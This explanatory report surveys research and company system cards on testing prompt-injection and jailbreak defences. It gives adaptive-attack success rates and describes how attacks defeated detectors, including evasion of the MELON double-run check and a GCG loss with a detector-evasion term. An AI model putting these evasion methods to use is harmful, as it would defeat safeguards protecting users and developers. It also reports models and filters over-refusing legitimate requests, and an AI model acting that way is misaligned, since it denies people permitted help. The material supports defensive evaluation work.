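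| StruQ | Trains the model on example injections | – | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on example injections | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether outside text makes a model forget a secret key | Almost no missed injections | Over 80% |
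| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

(For Data Sentinel, the last figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about as high as without a defence.)

The contrast is greatest for MetaSecAlign, PIGuard and MELON, which had looked almost perfect. Some of the other defences were already weak against the fixed template. Gemini followed the template's instructions in 30% of cases with no defence and 28% with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting barely helped. Under the search attack, undefended Gemini failed every time, usually within about 13 queries.

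The underlying model matters as much as the defence. The fixed template had a 0% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini without any protection, so even a defence that did nothing would have got a perfect result in that test. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases on undefended GPT-5 Mini and in 47% to 81% when the model had one of the external defences. Nasr and colleagues think a bigger budget would raise these rates too, but they didn't show it.

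They also write that prompt-based defences made models no more robust. But in their tests on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. Some of that drop may be chance, because results varied a lot between runs of the search and they ran it only once per scenario. In the human contest, Spotlighting gave GPT-5 Mini no clear protection.

PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but it also cut the share of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. A filter that blocks so much legitimate work will also block some attacks, and the researchers doubt that PIGuard would keep its advantage if someone tuned it to raise fewer false alarms.

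The MELON defence runs the model once normally and once with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the material. If the model takes the same action both times, MELON flags the material as containing an injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker had no information about this mechanism. When the attacker knew the mechanism, it soon found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and the success rate rose to 95%.

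Nasr and colleagues left designs such as CaMeL out of the twelve defences they tested. In these designs, a model plans all its actions before it reads any outside text. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. They argue that these designs suit only some tasks and make an assistant less useful, which is fair, because an assistant often has to read an email before it can know what to do. Still, the attacks beat all twelve defences partly because the study excluded the ones they could not have beaten.

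*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) recounts a similar result from earlier in 2025, when Qiusi Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50%.

### People against automated search

The contest offered $20,000 in prizes for 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five of the defences. Contestants wrote a text, watched what the assistant did with it and revised it. They weren't told whether a defence was present, but between them they eventually beat every challenge.

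On the 29 scenarios that people and the automated search both attempted, people succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. The comparison favours people, because a scenario counted for them if any of perhaps hundreds of contestants succeeded, while the search got a single run. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored lower than the search. So the search did roughly as well as a strong contestant, but much worse than the contestants combined.

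That makes the human advantage smaller than 100% against 69% suggests, but a defence that survives one run of an automated attack may still be broken by the next person who tries. Nasr and colleagues advise researchers who propose a defence to spend some time trying to break it by hand, since its designers know it best.

### The argument over attackers' budgets

One objection to such tests is that an attacker with unlimited time and money can break any defence, so the tests make good and bad defences look equally worthless. Real attackers have limits, so a defence that takes longer to break is better than one that breaks quickly.

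Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that the attacker's limits don't affect the test. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that, like encryption, rely on the amount of computation needed to break them, but they see an important difference between a computation beyond any present technology and one that needs a cluster of processors for a day.

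The attacks' query counts also weaken the objection somewhat. The search ran for at most 800 queries and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. For every combination of model and defence, the median successful attack took 110 queries or fewer. Few of these defences would have done much better against an attacker with an ordinary budget.

The reply is less convincing as a rule for comparing defences, because a yes-or-no verdict discards useful information. In one MELON challenge in the human contest, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. If every submission had the average chance of success, an attacker would need about 9 tries without MELON and 250 with it, or $9 and $250 at an invented price of $1 per try. The higher price would deter a thief who hopes to gain $100 from each victim, but not someone after a company's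 trade secrets.

(These are rates from a single scenario, and contestants kept resubmitting prompts that worked in order to shorten them. In several other challenges, submissions succeeded more often with a defence than without one, so the rates are rough at best.)

Testers usually allow every attack the same number of queries, even though the computation behind a query can vary by orders of magnitude. In *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose counting the total computation an attack uses instead. Testers could then compare models under attacks that use the same amount of computation, and ask whether an attack's results justify the computation it needs.

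The effort an attack takes, measured this way, can still mislead if the attacker has to make it only once. An attacker can put a working injection into a thousand emails, and can develop it on a private copy of the assistant, where failed attempts don't alert anyone.

Small budgets are the greater danger in practice because researchers usually have small budgets. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li, reported success rates of 0% to 1% when only the attacker's first turn was counted. The attacker is designed to change course after seeing each response, so stopping at the first turn removes its main strength.

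### Adaptive tests in 2026

By 2026, more researchers were running adaptive attacks, sometimes on their own defences. The attacks vary widely in strength, and so do the results.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack and the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the defences that had done best against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. Nasr and colleagues had measured adaptive success rates of 71% to 96% against the same three. The models and tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to treat "tested adaptively" as a single standard.

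*Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) reports that a more carefully worded prompt lowered the success rate of injections from 61% to 14%. The researchers then wrote two injections to counter the new wording. One raised the rate to 22% and the other to 43%. A tester who had thought only of the weaker one would have concluded that the prompt held up fairly well.

An adaptive attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to the defence. *RAISED* (2026) describes a training method against injections and tests it with a published adaptive attack. For most combinations of model and defence, the attack's score stayed at exactly zero, so the optimiser could not tell better attempts from worse ones. The paper notes that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and leaves these runs out of its results instead of reporting a 0% success rate.

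For detectors that try to recognise jailbreaks, attackers have a standard way to adapt. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) adds a penalty for being caught to GCG's usual loss:

$$\min_{s}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{jailbreak}}(s) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{evasion}}(s)$$

Here $s$ is the suffix. The first term falls as the model becomes more likely to agree, and the second depends on the detector under attack. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much jailbreak strength the attacker will give up to avoid detection. When attackers had full knowledge of the existing detectors, such attacks reduced the share of jailbreaks the detectors caught to nearly zero.

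#### A detector that reached 0%

Web agents, which click and type on a user's behalf, face prompt injections in the pages they visit. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested about ten defences on each of two kinds of agent, using pop-ups that looked ordinary but led somewhere harmful. An attacker who knew the defence could revise a pop-up over ten rounds. The attacker's success rate averaged about 92% for both kinds of agent.

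Adaptation explains less of that 92% than the study's title suggests. The fixed pop-ups already worked about 90% of the time on agents with no defence, and most defences barely lowered this. Adaptation had its clearest effect on SnapGuard, a defence that examines screenshots. When SnapGuard protected agents that also read the page's code, the attack's success rate rose from 15.9% with fixed pop-ups to 80.6% with adapted ones. The 15.9% was low mostly by accident, because plain borders in the screenshots triggered SnapGuard's check for image complexity.

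Zhang and colleagues then retrained another detector on their own attack pages, and the attacks' success rate fell from about 90% to 0%. But the retrained detector raised far more false alarms, flagging 39% of harmless pop-ups on one kind of agent and 77% on the other, compared with about 1% before. The 0% appears to have been measured on the fixed pages, since the rates before retraining match the study's results for those pages and not for the adapted ones. If so, nobody has yet tried to adapt an attack to the retrained detector.

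#### Defences that held, or partly held

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) describes a defence for groups of AI agents that work together on medical questions. The defence separates observations from recommendations and checks whether the observations support the claims in an injected text. An attacker that could rewrite its text up to five times reached its target in 54% to 84% of cases without the defence and 27% to 35% with it.

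This is a real reduction under an adaptive attack, but the attacker didn't know a defence existed. In a separate test, the researchers used their knowledge of the design to write attacks against each step of the defence. These succeeded only 3% to 14% of the time, but they weren't revised after failing. An attacker who knew the design and could revise failed attacks would be a harder test.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a model's system prompt and let an automated attacker try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. Five defences that relied on warnings, special formatting or screening of the user's input all leaked the secrets after 39 to 277 rounds, though none had failed so badly in a trial of 25 rounds. The best result came from a simple program that blocked any answer containing text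 from the system prompt. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, half of them with the other defences also switched on.

Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking AI systems. The experiment also favours the filter. The scoring program looked for exact copies of the secrets, the assistant's name or long phrases from the prompt, and the filter blocked much the same things. A secret revealed in a disguised form could have passed the filter and still been scored as no leak. The filter's perfect record therefore shows only that exact copies didn't get out, which its design made nearly certain.

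Deep and colleagues also conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke, but one of their tests complicates this. With all the defences except the output filter combined, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst leak scored 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so only fragments leaked, at least for 500 rounds.

This kind of filter works because the defender knows exactly which strings must not leave the system. Defenders can't list every harmful instruction in the same way, because a model can phrase them in countless ways, so the result doesn't transfer to jailbreaks.

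#### Newer models and stronger attackers

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that injections people wrote for a large public contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. These were saved attacks replayed on new models, and the Google DeepMind team wanted to know whether a stronger attacker could still find new attacks that worked.

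The researchers built 100 scenarios in which an assistant does a task with one set of tools while an attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool. The unrelated action is usually harmless, such as logging someone's vital signs during a task about booking a tutor, because the researchers wanted to measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source separately from whether it recognises danger. The attacker is a group of AI agents that work in parallel and share notes. It receives partial credit when the assistant uses the target tool with the wrong details, so it can tell which attempts came closer to succeeding.

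In its strongest configurations, this attacker found injections that worked on even the most robust models, including some that had looked secure on public benchmarks. Every target was less resistant to more capable attacking models, and several leading open models, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, showed little resistance.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, so the results apply to the model, not to Google's service. A model might also refuse a dangerous action where it would carry out a harmless one. Even so, a model that almost never follows the saved injections can still follow new ones, and an attacker built from AI models can improve as fast as its targets.

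## How AI developers test their own models against jailbreaks

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model and its safety tests. The cards report jailbreak results from many kinds of test, including replayed lists of prompts, automated attacks that adapt when they fail, and attempts by paid experts. The meaning of a 3% attack success rate therefore depends on which test produced it.

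### OpenAI's fixed set for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has the most detailed recent figures. For its "static" test, OpenAI instructed other AI models to write jailbreak prompts that would get past earlier GPT models. It then ran the same prompts on each model, without the public product's filters. OpenAI publishes the share of attacks each model refused, which the table converts into attack success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol is an older model, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are cheaper relatives of Astra.

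| Topic of the request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 94.2% | 26.2% | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| Biology, severe | 89.7% | 27.0% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Violence, moderate | 78.4% | 23.0% | 10.5% | 5.3% |
| Violence, severe | 51.7% | 10.7% | 9.5% | 1.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 41.0% | 12.5% | 20.2% | 8.5% |

OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts or name the judge in its description of the test. The widths of the published confidence intervals are roughly consistent with 350 to 400 prompts per topic.

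Some of the large drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra comes from how OpenAI built the test set. Suppose an old and a new model each comply with 10% of all possible jailbreaks, and their weaknesses are unrelated. If a tester collects only prompts that worked on the old model, the old model will comply with 100% of them and the new one with 10%, although neither is safer. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models were expected to do badly for this reason. *Path to Astra* still cites the cybersecurity result, in which Astra refused 91.5% of the time compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, in support of OpenAI's new training techniques.

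Comparisons among the three GPT-6 models are fairer because the prompts targeted earlier models. Astra clearly did best. Luna's scores are harder to interpret, since OpenAI thinks some of the higher ones may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

Astra might also have learned to recognise the attackers used in its training. To check, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of the training data, but the published rates combine the two halves. If Astra had refused every cybersecurity prompt from the familiar attackers, its overall rate of 8.5% would mean 17% on those from the unfamiliar one. That would still be a large improvement.

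### Adaptive tests of the same model

OpenAI also tested Astra against automated attackers that converse with the model and change their strategy based on its answers. Each attacker gets a limited number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help on any of them. OpenAI says Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which were quite different from the ones in its training. It shows the results in a chart but doesn't state the rates in the text, so they are hard to compare precisely with those from the static test.

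The same card allows a more useful comparison for cybersecurity, where OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on. The first two tests used ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks.

| Test | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying jailbreaks reported earlier | Fixed prompt set | No qualifying exploits |
| Systematic variations on established attacks | Closest to an unadapted attack | No successful exploits |
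| Automated search for new jailbreak techniques | Adaptive attack | Found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then addressed |

The search found a weakness that the old prompts and their variations had missed. The comparison isn't exact, though, because OpenAI says the new jailbreaks got help with developing exploits, which may be less than a finished exploit.

One measured part of this automated testing took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent processors, or about 23 years on a single one. This includes the computing used to run the model under attack, but not the attackers. OpenAI doesn't say how much computing it had used when the first new jailbreak appeared, so the estimate doesn't show how much is needed to jailbreak Astra. The attackers could also see the model's reasoning and the internal safety policies, which outsiders can't.

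Four private companies then looked for jailbreaks using both human expertise and automated tools. They could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, and they had worked with OpenAI on earlier models. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which cover both how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks and how much it damages the model's abilities. The testers may still have found weaker jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part or for how long, so it is hard to judge how strongly the result suggests that the safeguards are robust.

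Adaptive tests don't always produce worse scores than static ones. In the card's prompt injection tests, OpenAI used an automated attacker on dots, always-on assistants that run on Astra. The attacker revised an email after each failure and never succeeded in 2,638 attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, replayed 1,810 saved injections on Astra and estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario. The settings differed, since Gray Swan's scenarios involved coding, computer use and other tools. The email attacker may have failed because dots are robust in that setting, or because it was not good at finding their weaknesses.

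### Who decides what a model should refuse

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested whether Astra refuses harmful biology requests. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a reply wasn't blocked outright, a panel of AI models judged whether it still avoided answering the question.

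Astra refused over 97% of the biology jailbreaks in OpenAI's own test. It refused a smaller share of SecureBio's requests, even though OpenAI's test used fewer safeguards. The most likely reason is that SecureBio and OpenAI disagree about which requests are dangerous. SecureBio also found that Astra answered 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the added caution also affected some legitimate users.

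### What Anthropic, Google and xAI publish

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of single-turn jailbreak templates. xAI measures whether a template makes the model answer a request that it would otherwise have refused. This choice matters. In an invented example, a model answers 20 of 100 harmful requests without any jailbreak and 24 with one. The jailbreak changed the outcome for 4 of the 80 requests the model had refused, or 5%, but a user of the jailbreak gets 24% of the harmful answers. Both numbers are correct, and a reader needs to know which one a company has published.

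Google DeepMind's model card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, a model from August 2026, says less about jailbreaks. Under known limitations, it states that the company is working to improve jailbreak resistance and has strengthened some protections, but it gives no figures. Google researchers also work on adaptive testing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes, which are small classifiers that detect misuse from a model's internal signals, and reports early success in automating adaptive attacks on them.

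Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, performed similarly to the previous model, Opus 4.8, in multi-turn tests of harmful requests. It also found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved how Claude handled such requests on Anthropic's website, so results from the website may not apply to developers who use the model through the API without those instructions.

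Anthropic has also published results from adaptive attacks. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 gives success rates for automated prompt injection campaigns of 200 attempts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic staff and outsiders both attacked the cybersecurity safeguards of that later model, released in 2026.

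### The public tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented test with human testers was of Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what a user sends to Claude and what Claude writes back. Anthropic trained them on examples that a model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The filters were designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests without being redesigned for each one (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*).

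Anthropic invited outsiders to attack the filters twice. The first exercise used a prototype, and the second used an improved version.

| | Bug bounty, 2024 | Public demonstration, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active | 339 |
| Estimated time | More than 3,000 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours over one week |
| Task | Get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions | Pass eight levels, with questions about chemical weapons |
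| Reward | Up to $15,000 | $55,000 paid in total |
| Outcome | No universal jailbreak | Four people passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

The prototype used in the bounty refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic's researchers changed the filters to reduce both problems, then tested the new version on 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points.

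Most attempts failed, as expected from the 4.4% success rate. But a group of motivated people found a universal jailbreak in a week, and the rate gave no indication of whether they would.

The hours make the two public exercises easier to interpret. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate, averaging one every $m$ hours, the chance of finding none in $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{none in } t) = e^{-t/m}$$

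With $t = 3{,}000$, this chance falls to 5% when $m$ is about 1,000. The bounty result is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average as low as 1,000 hours per jailbreak. The later demonstration produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, which is also consistent with that average, though the filters had changed. Going 3,000 hours without a jailbreak was not strong evidence that the system would withstand another 3,000.

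### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models with the cooperation of leading companies, measures safeguards by how long its own experts take to defeat them. According to *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025), AISI had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

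AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one and more than 7 hours to break the other. The resulting attacks worked about equally well, so success rates alone would not have shown this difference. AISI attributes such progress to extra layers of protection, including Constitutional Classifiers at Anthropic, and to companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks.

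The time a jailbreak takes also shows where a company has concentrated its defences. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies says it took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much harder to break than less capable ones, which suggests that the strength of safeguards depends on the work a company puts into them.

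When every system eventually fails, the time needed to develop an attack is more informative than a percentage and relates more directly to the resources an attacker needs. It also helps indicate who might succeed. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did to develop an attack like the 7-hour one, but not to copy a published one.

But expert time is a rough measure. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the difference between the two tests as "a roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations, but each test produced only one time. If successes come at a constant rate, as assumed earlier, a single success after 7 hours is compatible with an average of about 2 to 280 hours, and the true ratio between the two systems could be anywhere from barely above 1 to more than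 1,600.

The two times also measure different work. The 10-minute attack used a publicly known vulnerability, so its time leaves out any effort others spent finding it, while the 7-hour attack required a new jailbreak. That difference is better evidence of progress than the ratio, because the public attacks the expert knew about were no longer enough on the second system.

The 7 hours also can't be compared directly with the 3,700 hours of Anthropic's demonstration. The first figure is for specialists who break models for a living, while the second is the combined time of hundreds of people with different skills, many of whom probably tried the same things. To compare two systems by time, a tester needs similar experts, the same access, the same definition of success and preferably more than one attempt at each.

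### Why developers keep fixed sets

Developers can easily run a fixed set of jailbreak prompts on every version of a model, and the scores are comparable because the prompts don't change. A sudden rise in the success rate then suggests a change in the model rather than chance differences between attacks. OpenAI uses saved jailbreaks this way, as a regression test, to check that a new model hasn't lost protection its predecessors had.

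An AISI expert broke one system in 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. The developer might have caught the weakness by replaying known attacks before release. In its latest tests, AISI found that some systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks.

A test set is useful for comparing models only for a while, because they all approach a perfect score as they improve. One commentary, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, calls Anthropic's test of plainly harmful requests saturated because Opus 4.5 handled 99.78% of them properly. Failures are then so rare, about one in 450 requests, that the judge's own mistakes matter. OpenAI has dropped two of its prompt-injection tests because they were also saturated.

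Developers then have to replace the test set or make it harder, which makes scores hard to compare over time. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest scores, because the prompts, judges and policies have all changed. Anthropic likewise updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new threats.

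Fixed sets of jailbreak prompts are most useful for testing against attackers who copy existing jailbreaks. In its risk report, Anthropic assesses highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks as a separate threat, and lists a bug bounty and a rapid-response process among its protections. A developer can test for this threat directly by replaying public jailbreaks, if it repeats the test whenever a new one appears.
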